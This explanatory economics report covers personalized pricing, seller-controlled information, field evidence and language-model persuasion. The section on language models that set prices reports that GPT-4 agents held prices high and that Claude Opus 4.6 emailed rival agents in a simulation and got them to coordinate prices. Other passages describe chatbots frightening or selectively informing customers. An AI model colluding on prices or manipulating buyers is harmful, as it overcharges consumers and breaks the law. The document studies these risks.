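Competition doesn't solve the problem here, because banks compete over the account charge, which customers notice, but not over a fee that customers don't expect to pay. In the same example with perfect competition, a bank without data uses its profits from naive customers to pay everyone $1 to open an account. When banks have data, careful customers lose this subsidy and naive ones pay higher overdraft fees. The careful customers' surplus falls from $5.13 to $5 and the naive customers' from $4.13 to $3, while the banks earn no profit either way. Competition therefore gives more protection to a customer who overrates a water filter than to one who forgets to cancel her cartridges.

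Whether rival firms have the same data may also matter. In a model by Johnen (2015), firms compete less when each has its own information about which customers are naive, and consumers gain from a policy that discloses this information to all firms.

Heidhues and Kőszegi show that naivete-based discrimination never makes everybody better off, but it doesn't always reduce total surplus. Suppose only careful customers cause waste, for example by cutting short useful phone calls to avoid extra charges. A phone company that can identify these customers has no reason to charge them for extra minutes, so the waste disappears. If the waste instead comes from selling worthless rustproofing to naive car buyers, identifying those buyers has no effect, because the dealer already offers it to everyone and only naive buyers accept. In 2017, Heidhues and Kőszegi acknowledged that there was little direct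 evidence of firms discriminating in this way.

### When the seller controls what customers learn

So far, the seller has not tried to change customers' beliefs. A seller that also gives advice can influence what customers know about a product before they decide what to pay.

Suppose that the 18 customers' valuations of $50, $100 and $150 are all correct because their pipes differ, and that filters cost nothing to supply. If the customers know their own values, the best uniform price earns the store $1,200, as before. If they know only that the three values are equally likely, each expects a benefit of $100. The store can then charge $100, sell to all 18 and earn $1,800, as much as it could earn with perfect personalized prices. Six customers lose $50 each and six gain $50 each, so the customers as a group break even.

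*Information Design and Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2026) studies a more general version in which a seller offers several qualities at public prices. Normally, a customer who cares a lot about quality can buy the cheaper model instead, so the seller has to leave her some surplus to sell her the better one. If she knows only roughly how much quality is worth to her, the seller can leave her less. The seller always earns more by grouping customers with similar values, telling them only which group they are in, and offering one product to each group.

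This is because vagueness costs the seller very little. Giving everyone in a narrow group the same quality is slightly inefficient, but keeping them unsure of exactly how much they value quality lets the seller charge customers who value it more a higher price for better quality. If the group becomes ten times narrower, the loss shrinks roughly a thousandfold and the gain only a hundredfold, so the gain is larger when the group is narrow enough. In one of the paper's examples, a seller with a continuous range of qualities does best to offer just two. A store's chatbot could do something similar by recommending the under-sink model without saying how much better it is for this customer than the jug.

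Customers in this model lose out because they lack information, not because they are gullible. They understand how the seller chooses what to reveal, so their beliefs are correct on average. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2022) describe the assumptions of *Screening with Persuasion* as an extreme case, in which customers begin by knowing only the overall distribution of values and the seller can reveal as much or as little as it likes. The seller has less control over what a customer knows if she can look up information herself, such as her town's water report.

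The seller in the original model must also know the distribution of customers' values. Balcan, Pagare and Singh, in *Learning to Price with Persuasion*, relax this requirement with an algorithm that learns a nearly optimal combination of prices and information from a sample of customers' values. They suggest that labels such as "Amazon's Choice" already act as signals of this kind. When a platform provides the information instead of the seller, the platform's interests matter too. *Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening* (2026) finds that the range of products on offer has to grow as the platform becomes less biased.

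### Using data to find misleading products

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models customers who don't realize how much a platform knows. The platform recommends one product at a time, each either good or worthless. Some worthless products are "glossy," meaning their faults stay hidden for a while. The platform sets the price at the customer's current estimate of the product's worth.

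Suppose a month's use of a good water filter is worth $30. The customer thinks there is a 50% chance that her filter is good, so she pays $15 a month. She knows that half of all worthless filters never show any sign of trouble. As months pass without trouble, she rightly becomes more confident that her filter is good. Her estimate approaches two-thirds, and the price approaches $20. If the platform knows no more than she does, she breaks even on average, because what she overpays for worthless filters balances what she underpays for good ones.

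Now the platform learns from similar customers which filters are glossy. If a glossy filter's faults will stay hidden for years, the platform has a reason to recommend it, because the customer will keep paying more for something worthless. If the faults will show within weeks, the platform would soon lose those sales, so it does better to recommend a filter that is more likely to be good. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the data harms customers on average when faults stay hidden for a long time and helps them when faults show quickly. In the first case, a larger range of products can also make customers worse off, because the platform is more likely to find a glossy one to sell.

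These results depend on the customer not suspecting anything. If she understood what the platform knew, she could treat a recommendation for any product other than the one she already thought best as a warning sign, and the platform could no longer profit from its data. In the model, a seller can also mislead people without telling them anything false, just by choosing products whose good first impressions last.

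### Why price and persuasion can do more together

Suppose that a filter costs nothing to supply and is worth $50 to each of two customers, both of whom know this. One has small children, and a frightening message about contamination would raise what she is willing to pay to $90. The other would ignore it. The store's revenue from the two is:

| | Same price for both | Individual prices |
|---|---|---|
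| No message | $100 | $100 |
| Frightening message | $100 | $140 |

In this example, the store has no reason to set individual prices if it can't change the parent's mind, because both customers would pay the same. It also has no reason to frighten her if it must charge everyone the same price. It could charge $90, but then it would sell only one filter, so it would keep the price at $50, and she would still get a filter for what it is worth. If the store can do both, it can charge her $90, and the additional $40 is entirely her loss.

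Any high personal price risks losing the sale, so charging the parent $90 pays only if the message works more than five times in nine. Unlike an advertisement with a printed price, a chatbot can improve those odds by checking how she reacts before it quotes a price.

Persuasion doesn't always make personalized prices more valuable. When the store told its 18 customers nothing about their pipes, they all became willing to pay the same amount, so personalizing prices added nothing. Persuasion and personalized pricing reinforce each other when a message affects some customers much more than others. Messages tailored to individual beliefs seem more likely to have this effect than a single message for everyone, though experiments are needed to test how well tailoring works.

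### Who decides that a belief is a mistake?

All of these calculations require someone to decide what the product is truly worth to the customer. Eliaz and Spiegler assume that the seller predicts customers' tastes correctly and the customers don't. They point out that this assumption doesn't affect which menu the seller should offer, but it is crucial for deciding who is better or worse off. Similarly, in the bank example, the same pattern of overdrafts can reflect either a service the customer values or a costly mistake.

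Factual beliefs can be checked against evidence that doesn't depend on the store's or the customer's opinion. If tests show that the worried shopper's risk is 1% instead of the 4% she feared, the filter is worth $80 to her, not $200. Scientists may disagree about the risk from small amounts of a chemical, and a test may be out of date, but they broadly agree on what kind of evidence would settle the question. But no water test could show that she was wrong to count a child's illness as a $4,000 loss, because that figure reflects her own judgment about what matters.

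There is often no agreed way to tell whether a moral belief is mistaken. Suppose a customer pays $7 for coffee that she values at $4 as a drink, and pays the other $3 because she believes she should support fair wages. She breaks even if that belief counts as something she cares about, but loses $3 if it counts as a mistake. Even a philosopher who believes in objective moral truths has no test that a store or regulator could use to decide which it is. Political convictions raise the same difficulty. An investigation might establish whether a water authority hid its test results, but not whether government ought to run the water supply.

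Economists usually treat such convictions as preferences, on the grounds that people are the best judges of what they care about. One objection is that people sometimes later regret their convictions, but this regret shows only that they now disagree with their earlier selves. If a former cult member wishes she had never paid for its courses, an observer who calls the payments a mistake is siding with her later self, unless the cult also misled her about facts.

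Many moral purchases depend on facts. Bar-Gill describes diners who would pay more for a steak if they thought the cow was grass-fed or well treated. How the cow was raised is a factual question, even if their concern for animals is a matter of values. If the restaurant has misled them, they have overpaid by their own standards, whether or not they are right to care. The same is true of the coffee if the extra $3 never reaches the growers.

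This distinction limits what a regulator could do about overpricing. Bar-Gill proposes capping each customer's price at the product's true value to that customer, though he recognizes that regulators would need a lot of information to set these caps. For a water filter, they might use local water tests. For halal meat, they would have to decide whether a customer's religious duty was a genuine benefit or a misperception, which most people would not want a government to do.

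Treating every conviction as a preference also has a drawback, because the seller may have created the conviction. If a chatbot persuades a parent that she has a duty to buy the most expensive filter, she becomes willing to pay more, which makes the price look fair. If the chatbot lied to her or pressured her while she was frightened, one can still object to that without deciding what parents owe their children.

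## Evidence on personalized and algorithmic pricing in real markets

Theory doesn't settle whether companies personalize prices in practice, or how much companies and customers gain or lose when they do. Economists have estimated how much companies would earn from personalized prices, often without any customer paying one. Reporters and regulators have looked for companies that charge them. Other researchers have studied whether competing sellers' pricing software can raise prices for everybody, which could happen even if the sellers knew nothing about their customers.

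### A price experiment on paying customers

The best field evidence comes from ZipRecruiter, an American website where employers pay a monthly fee to advertise jobs and receive résumés. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports two randomized experiments run there in 2015. The customers were small firms, typically with fewer than 50 employees, that had reached the payment page for the first time. The standard price was $99 a month.

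In the first experiment, ZipRecruiter showed each of 7,867 firms one of ten prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 reduced sales by only about a quarter. Since serving an extra customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, $99 was far too low to maximize its profit.

Dubé and Misra then built a statistical model of how likely each firm was to buy at a given price. The model used answers firms gave when they registered, such as their state, the kind of job they wanted to fill and the benefits they offered employees. The researchers used it to calculate the most profitable single price for all firms and the most profitable price for each firm. The table shows averages for every firm that reached the payment page, including those that didn't buy.

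| Pricing | Monthly price | Expected revenue per firm | Consumer surplus per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best uniform price | $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalized, no limit | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalized, capped at $499 | $126 to $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Without a cap, personalized prices raise ZipRecruiter's revenue by 19% and lower consumer surplus by 25%. Its business customers lose about three times as much as it gains. But 63% of them would pay less than the uniform price, so the loss comes from a minority that would pay much more.

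The estimate is also least reliable at those very high prices. About a quarter of the recommended prices were above $399, the most that any firm had been offered, so the model extrapolated how customers would react to them. ZipRecruiter's managers said they were unlikely to charge more than $499, partly because they feared losing customers' goodwill. With prices capped at $499, revenue is still 8% higher than under the best uniform price, but consumer surplus is only 2% lower.

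The second experiment tested the capped prices on new customers. Average revenue per firm was $22.57 for firms shown a price of $99, $37.79 for those shown $249, and $41.59 for the 2,485 shown a personalized price. Personalized prices earned 10% more than the $249 price, close to the model's prediction, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069).

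ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249 soon after the first experiment and kept it there until at least 2021. According to the model's estimates, a better uniform price would have achieved about 65% of the revenue gain from replacing the $99 price with unlimited personalized prices. A company that has never tested its prices may gain more from finding the right uniform price than from learning about individual customers.

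Personalized pricing looks better if smaller and poorer customers matter more. The firms that got lower prices tended to be smaller and to offer fewer benefits. When Dubé and Misra used welfare measures that give more weight to customers with little surplus, uncapped personalized prices scored higher than the best uniform price. They also found that restricting the seller's data didn't reliably help customers, and some restrictions left them with less surplus than when the seller used all of it.

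The study doesn't show what would happen in an ordinary shop. Its customers were businesses, and they had a reason to answer the registration questions truthfully because ZipRecruiter used the answers to find suitable applicants. Shoppers likewise tell a chatbot things in order to get good advice. But ZipRecruiter didn't ask about political, moral or factual beliefs.

### Browsing records and cab rides

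How much a seller gains from personalized pricing depends heavily on which data it has. Shiller (2020) estimated that setting a price for each household would have raised Netflix's profit by 0.25% using demographic data alone, and by 12.99% with web-browsing histories. An earlier version, *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (Shiller, 2016), put the gain from browsing data at 14.55% and calculated that some customers would have paid nearly twice as much as others.

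The figures depend on a model of demand, because no Netflix customer paid these prices. They suggest that records of people's behavior predict spending much better than their age or income. That fits the survey evidence, in which spending habits were more useful than a long list of personal facts. Beliefs might predict spending better than age and income but less well than behavior, though Shiller's comparison doesn't isolate them.

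A seller can also learn from customers' repeated choices. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.9 million ride requests on Liftago, a taxi app in Prague. Nearby drivers bid for each ride, and the rider chooses among offers with different prices and waiting times or rejects them all. A rider who repeatedly pays extra for a shorter wait reveals that she values her time highly. On average, riders would pay about $13 to avoid an hour's wait, and the top quarter valued their time about 3.5 times as highly as the bottom quarter.

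The researchers then simulated what would happen if Liftago set the prices itself. If it used no data about individual riders, consumer surplus would fall by 36% compared with the auction, and drivers' profits would fall by 74%. If it then personalized prices, consumer surplus would fall by a further 2.5%, but 62.5% of riders would be better off than under uniform prices. *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that riders who are most sensitive to both price and waiting would get almost three times as much surplus, while the least sensitive would lose about half of theirs.

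In both the Prague and ZipRecruiter studies, giving the seller more power over its uniform price matters more than personalizing prices. Both studies find that most customers gain from personalization, but customers as a whole lose. A survey asking customers whether they paid more or less would therefore be misleading about the total effect.

Liftago could get some of the benefit without individual data by charging everyone more for a shorter wait. Riders in a hurry would identify themselves by choosing the faster car. Buchholz and colleagues estimate that this would capture about two-thirds of the profit Liftago could gain by learning how impatient each rider is. The simulation assumes that drivers would stay on the app despite much lower earnings, which is more plausible for a small platform than for one that drivers depend on.

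### Do companies actually set personalized prices?

In August 2026, the FTC wrote that the extent to which businesses use personalized pricing "is not well understood". Its use is hard to measure partly because each customer sees only her own price. If she checks again later or on another device, the price may differ because of demand, location or a random test rather than personalization.

Individual discounts are easier to document than individual surcharges because companies advertise the discounts, as Amazon does with its personalized deals. The dispute is mainly about whether companies secretly use personal data to raise some customers' prices or to withhold discounts from people who seem willing to pay full price.

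In July 2024, the FTC ordered eight companies, including the consultancies McKinsey and Accenture and the pricing company Revionics, to describe the pricing services they sold to other businesses. The agency published preliminary staff findings in January 2025, days before the change of administration. Stephanie Nguyen, the FTC's former chief technologist, told Dayen (2025), a journalist at *The American Prospect*, that the eight companies had more than 250 clients. The companies' services included individually targeted prices, customer segmentation and tools that change which products appear first. For example, a customer who clicks on fast shipping might seem to be in enough of a hurry to accept a higher price.

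These findings show that companies were selling the tools, but not how many of the 250 clients used them to personalize prices, since a client could buy a ranking tool or ordinary pricing advice instead. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, opposed releasing the findings (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study*) and later closed the inquiry. By October 2026, the agency had concluded that it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the earlier study, according to *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026).

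#### Instacart's price tests

Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups ran the largest public test of grocery prices on the delivery service Instacart (summarized in James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). They recruited 437 volunteers to shop for identical baskets at the same time and analyzed the results of 193. About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, with differences of up to 23%. Totals for identical baskets varied by about 7% on average.

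Instacart said that the tests were random and that it didn't use personal, demographic or individual behavioral data to set item prices online. The study doesn't contradict this. If the assignment was random, a rich shopper and a poor one were equally likely to see the higher price. To demonstrate personalized pricing, a study would have to find that shoppers with particular characteristics saw higher prices more often than chance would explain.

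Even so, a random price test can be the first step towards personalized pricing, as it was at ZipRecruiter, where the results of a random test made the later personalized prices possible. A store that records who saw each price and who bought could do the same. Instacart has not said it plans to. Consumer Reports later reported that the company had stopped offering the technology behind the simultaneous price differences at Target and Costco. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't share pricing information with it directly.

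Customers may object even to random price differences. In a September 2025 survey of American adults, 72% of those who had used Instacart in the past year opposed the company charging different users different prices for any reason.

#### Prices based on location

Some of the clearest examples involve location. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, describes a lawsuit in which several California district attorneys alleged that Target's app showed the same customer different prices depending on whether she was in the store or the parking lot. Target paid $5 million to settle in 2022. The alleged practice used personal data about the customer's location but didn't require guessing her opinions or character.

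Dayen reports that booking sites quoted a reporter for SFGATE, a San Francisco news site, $829 a night for a hotel when he browsed from San Francisco, and more than $500 less when he made his browser appear to be in Phoenix or Kansas City. This is good evidence that his apparent location affected the quotes. It doesn't show that the sites had estimated what he in particular would pay, because they may have shown everyone in San Francisco the same price.

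#### Kroger, Delta and ride-hailing

Kroger, a large American grocery chain, has repeatedly denied privacy campaigners' claims that it uses surveillance pricing. There is strong evidence that it collects shoppers' data, but that evidence does not show whether it uses the data to set prices. One customer profile ran to 62 pages, and Consumer Reports found that Kroger sold shoppers' data to other companies for targeted advertising. Kroger confirmed that it uses digital shelf labels to change prices quickly, but said that personal data play no part in those changes.

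The argument about airline pricing began when Delta told investors in 2025 that software from Fetcherr, an Israeli pricing company, would help set fares on up to 20% of its flights by the end of the year. Delta's president called having "the right offer in your hand at the right time" a "Holy Grail". Fetcherr's website had advertised "hyper-personalization" using customers' past purchases and predicted value, but the company later removed that section.

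Delta replied that critics were spreading misinformation, that it wouldn't use personal data to target customers, and that it was using AI to improve its existing pricing process. Fetcherr's system also uses market data such as orders, competitors' fares and the weather, none of which requires knowing who the passenger is. Delta may not have bought everything Fetcherr says it can provide, and only Delta's pricing records could show whether it did.

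The New York City Council cited a whistleblower at a major ride-hailing company who said its app charged more to people with low phone batteries, because they might have no other way home. The council didn't name the company, and no one has publicly tested the claim. Uber faced a similar suspicion in 2016, when its head of economic research, Keith Chen, said that people with low batteries were more willing to accept surge prices but that Uber didn't use this information to set fares.

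Industry representatives and campaigners draw opposite conclusions from this record. MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026) reports that NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, told the FTC that the agency lacked evidence of "a widespread problem". Lee Hepner, a lawyer who campaigns for restrictions, told Dayen that businesses opposing a California bill had openly admitted to practices the bill would ban. But the bill covered pricing based on personal data in general, so some of those businesses may have been defending ordinary targeted discounts. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst interviewed for Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), thinks personalized pricing isn't widespread among mainstream retailers but is becoming more common.

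#### The FTC's new inquiry

The FTC (2026) began a second inquiry on October 28, 2026, this time questioning companies that set prices themselves. It sent orders to Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. They must describe the data, tools and procedures they use to set prices and, for companies with gig workers, pay. The agency can go to court if they don't comply.

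The FTC issued the orders under its power to study markets without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, so they aren't accusations. Each company has 45 days to respond after receiving its order, so the first deadlines fall around mid-December. The FTC hasn't announced any findings or a date for publishing them.

### No documented case of pricing on beliefs

There appears to be no documented case of a company basing a price on a customer's inferred political, moral or factual beliefs. The FTC's proposed policy statement gives no example of a company using religious or political views to set prices. The practices alleged against Target, the hotel sites and the ride-hailing company involve location or phone batteries.

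The closest precedent may be face-to-face haggling. Dubé and Misra cite a 2004 study by the economist John List, which found that sports-card dealers used a buyer's minority status as a clue to what he would pay. The dealers were guessing from group membership, much as a seller might guess from a political label, and didn't need to know what any buyer believed.

Prices can also vary with political views without anyone intending it. San Francisco is more Democratic than most of the United States, so if people browsing from there were shown higher hotel prices, Democrats would be more likely to pay them. An investigator who found that Democrats paid more couldn't conclude that the booking site had inferred their politics.

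A direct audit could distinguish between these explanations. Testers could ask a store's chatbot for the price of the same water filter hundreds of times, keeping the account, location and time of day as similar as possible. Half of the requests, chosen at random, would include a remark that the water authority can't be trusted. A consistent difference in quotes or discounts would show that the remark affected the price. Testers would also need to try a remark that conveyed the same urgency without the distrust, to find out whether the system was responding to the belief or just to signs of urgency.

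A null result from one store would be weak evidence about others, and a store could avoid detection by giving belief-based discounts only to established customers. Companies also have reasons not to try belief-based pricing, because a poor prediction loses sales and public discovery could cost much more. The lack of documented cases could therefore mean that companies don't do it, that a few do it secretly, or that nobody has run the right test.

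### Algorithms that raise prices for everyone

Pricing software can harm customers even when it charges them all the same price. If competing sellers' algorithms learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable, they may keep prices high for everyone. The software needs data on its seller's costs and sales and on rivals' prices, but not on who the customers are.

The earlier example of two competing filter brands shows how this can work. Suppose 80 such customers arrive every day and split evenly between the two stores. Under normal competition, each store charges $40 and earns $1,600 a day. If both charged $60 and everybody still bought, each would earn $2,400.

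Either store could earn more for a day by cutting its price to $50, which would win ten of its rival's customers and bring in $2,500. But if the rival responded by charging $40 from the next day, the first store could earn no more than $1,600 a day. After a single gain of $100, it would lose at least $800 a day until prices recovered. If the rival's software responded within minutes, the store wouldn't have a full day to earn the extra $100.

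Tacit collusion occurs when sellers sustain high prices without an agreement. People can do this, but they have to watch their rivals closely and trust that rivals will respond to a price cut. Algorithms are good at tracking prices and responding to changes, so economists wanted to know whether they would learn to collude on their own.

#### Simulated markets

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing algorithms would learn to collude in a simulated market. The algorithms used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps updating an estimate of how profitable each possible price is, given the prices both sellers charged in the last round. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and the researchers gave them no goal except profit.

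Two algorithms typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that sellers would gain by acting as a single monopolist instead of competing normally. With four sellers, the figure fell to a little over half. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then rose gradually to their old level. This pattern of punishment and recovery is important because high prices alone could just mean that the algorithms hadn't learned to compete.

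The result doesn't transfer easily to a real shop. The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on their strategies, in a market where demand hardly changed and both sellers used similar software. A company that experimented with real prices for that long would lose a great deal of money. The result also depends on how the algorithms learn. In later simulations, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much closer to the competitive level when algorithms also worked out what they would have earned at prices they hadn't tried.

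Prices can also rise without any punishment strategy. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied American online retailers of allergy medicine, some of which updated prices hourly and others daily or weekly. A slow retailer has little reason to cut its price if it knows a faster one will undercut it almost immediately. In Brown and MacKay's model of this market, differences in updating speed and automatic responses to rivals raised average prices by about 5%.

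#### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence of a similar effect in a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations there must report every price change to a public database, so researchers and competitors can follow prices almost minute by minute. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used this database in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened when stations adopted the software.

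The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden shifts in how a station set its prices, such as more frequent changes and faster responses to rivals. Since stations might adopt software because their local market was already changing, the researchers used decisions made by each brand's headquarters to help isolate the effect of adoption.

Adopting the software raised profit margins by an estimated 9% on average, but only at stations with nearby competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted it and didn't change if only one did. Better demand forecasting would presumably have helped stations without competitors too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. Margins also took about a year to rise, as one would expect if the algorithms had to learn.

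This evidence is indirect because the researchers couldn't inspect the software or confirm that every station they counted as an adopter was using it. Managers may also have changed their approach once they saw that a rival responded instantly. In either case, drivers paid more even though each station displayed the same price to everyone.

#### Language models that set prices

Language models' training text already includes a great deal about markets, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn about pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues had simulated. In each round, an agent received past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself, but it couldn't communicate with its rival.

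The agents reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small changes in the prompt had a large effect on prices, which were higher when it told agents not to undermine profitability than when it reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Neither prompt mentioned collusion. The agents' notes included concerns about starting a price war, and further tests suggested that these concerns helped keep prices high.

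This makes intention hard to judge. A shopkeeper could write a sensible instruction to protect profit, never contact a competitor, and still charge a price that customers would normally associate with a cartel. The risk may be greater if many shops use the same model, since their agents are likely to reason in similar ways.

Later experiments have extended these results to other settings. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) found in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* that agents selling several products could divide the market, with each agent specializing in a different one. In 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while running a simulated vending-machine business, emailed competing agents and persuaded them to coordinate prices. Unlike the behavior in the study by Fish and colleagues, this was an explicit agreement, which would be ordinary price-fixing if human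 managers made it. All of these markets were artificial, and there is no public evidence of language-model agents sustaining high prices in a real one.

#### Shared pricing software

Sellers can also coordinate through a company that advises all of them. RealPage, an American software company, combined data from landlords in the same city and recommended rents. The US Justice Department sued it, and Dayen reports that some large landlords agreed in settlements to end the practice. This differs from the petrol-station case because the landlords gave information to a common adviser, whereas two algorithms can learn to respond to each other from public prices alone. As Dayen describes them, RealPage's recommendations depended on data about competing landlords, not on tenants' beliefs.

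However, if competing stores' algorithms learned to collude by not offering discounts to each other's customers, each store could charge its own customers more. But personalized offers are usually private, and an algorithm can't retaliate against a price cut it can't detect, so personalized pricing might instead make collusion harder to sustain. None of the field studies described here tests which effect is stronger.

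## Does knowing a person's beliefs make a message more persuasive?

A store that charges everyone the same price can still use a customer's beliefs to decide what to tell her. This is worthwhile only if a tailored message works better than a good message written for everybody. In theory the advantage can be large, but in experiments with language models it has mostly been small or uncertain.

### A model with rational customers

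In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much a speaker can gain by choosing what information to reveal to a listener who reasons perfectly and knows the speaker's motives. Their main example is a prosecutor trying to convince a judge, but the same math applies to a store trying to persuade a customer.

Suppose a water filter costs $100. It is worth $200 to a customer whose water it suits and nothing to anyone else, so a customer buys it if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to suit her water. In a group of 100 customers with old pipes, the filter suits 30. They all know this rate but not who the 30 are, so without more information none of them buys. If the store told each customer whether the filter suits her water, 30 would buy.

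The store can sell more by offering a test, such as a questionnaire about plumbing, that ends in "recommended" or "not recommended." The store designs the test to recommend the filter to all 30 customers it suits and to 30 of the other 70. A customer who gets a recommendation knows that it is right half the time, which is just enough to persuade her, so 60 people buy. No test could sell more, because the filter must suit at least half of the buyers and it suits only 30 people.

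The store also has a second group of 100 customers with newer pipes, and the filter suits only 10 of them. By the same reasoning, with the best test for this group, those 10 and 10 others get a recommendation to buy, and all 20 do. With a separate test for each group, the store sells to 80 of its 200 customers, or 40%.

| Test | Buyers with old pipes | Buyers with newer pipes | Share of all customers who buy |
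|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient test for everyone | 60 | 0 | 30% |
| Strict test for everyone | 38 | 20 | 29% |
| Separate tests | 60 | 20 | 40% |

The lenient test, designed for old pipes, recommends the filter to three in seven of the people it doesn't suit. In the second group, that produces about 39 wrong recommendations for every 10 right ones, so nobody there trusts the test enough to buy. The strict test wrongly recommends the filter to only one in nine unsuited customers, which persuades the second group but gives up sales in the first. A single test with several grades of recommendation can't beat 30% either.

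Customers gain nothing on average from the separate tests, since half of the buyers gain $100 and the other half lose $100. Giving everyone the strict test would have left the first group about $2,200 better off in total, with only two or three fewer sales than the lenient test.

Tailoring helps the store in this example because the two groups start with different beliefs, but the store has to know which group each customer belongs to. A customer with newer pipes who gets the lenient test won't buy, and one with old pipes who gets the strict test buys 38% of the time instead of 60%. Even so, separate tests beat a single test if the store identifies the group correctly more than about 53% of the time. The threshold was two-thirds in the earlier example of personalized prices. Both thresholds depend on the numbers used in the examples. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies the harder problem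 of a sender who doesn't know the relevant rate and wants a message that still works in the worst case.

### What the model assumes

The customers in this model know how the test works, share the store's starting estimate and update their beliefs correctly. Real customers may be easier to persuade, because few of them ask how often a chatbot recommends a filter to people who don't need one, or harder, because people sometimes ignore good evidence.

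The model also assumes that the store is bound to its test and can't alter or hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider this assumption natural for test drives and trial software, where customers see the result directly. It is less natural for a chatbot, because the customer sees only the recommendation and the store wants to recommend the filter to everyone.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption by letting the sender sometimes replace the official message with whatever it prefers. Suppose the store's customers suspect that it sometimes ignores the test and recommends the filter anyway. The store can compensate by making the real test stricter, and it can still sell to 60 customers with old pipes if they think it ignores the test at most three times in seven. Past that point, no recommendation persuades them. For customers with newer pipes, the limit is one time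 in nine. The more a customer doubts that she needs a filter, the more honest the store must be to sell her one. Kamenica and Gentzkow make a related point about a car salesman, who can gain credibility by telling some buyers that a car isn't right for them.

Language models can learn to choose information strategically, at least when the listener is another model. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had models argue for claims taken from debating sites and similar sources. Stronger models changed the listener's views more, and training by trial and error made even a small Llama model much more persuasive. The 45 human participants only checked whether the listener's reactions were reasonable, so the study doesn't show how well these strategies would work on humans.

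### The largest experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise estimate of how much tailoring adds to persuasion. It reports three experiments in Britain, with a combined sample size of 76,977, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

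The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the arguments. The simplest was to tell the model how strongly the participant agreed with the position and the reasons they had given. The second was to train models on past conversations that included this information, along with nine facts about each participant such as age, gender, party and ideology. The third was to use a separate model, trained on the same information, to pick the reply that seemed most likely to persuade the participant from several options.

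Together, these methods added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. If an ordinary conversation moved average agreement from 50 to 58.5, a personalized one would move it to about 58.9. No single method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Other changes did much more:

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
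| Personalizing the arguments | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one GPT-4o message | 2.94 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better prompts raised it by as much as 27%. Post-training is further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text. The best prompt told the model to provide information. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

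One of the eight prompts called for moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. This prompt did significantly worse than a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. A model that wasn't told someone's values would have had to guess them, so this is weak evidence against the technique. But it suggests that a seller can't count on moral appeals to outperform plain facts.

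The most persuasive models were often less accurate. When told to rely on information, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other prompts. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A seller who rewarded a chatbot only for changing minds could make it less truthful without asking it to lie.

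These results are about political opinions, and a customer deciding whether to buy a water filter may respond differently. Still, the results suggest that a store would gain more from a chatbot with many relevant facts about water than from one that knew how each customer votes.

### What the GPT-4 debates showed

An earlier experiment seemed to find a much larger effect. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025) had 900 people debate political and social questions for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. They gave some opponents the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They also told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

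In the study's best-known result, GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with human opponents who had no personal information. That would mean, for example, an increase from 30% to 44% in the share of people who ended above a given level of agreement. This comparison combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of tailoring.

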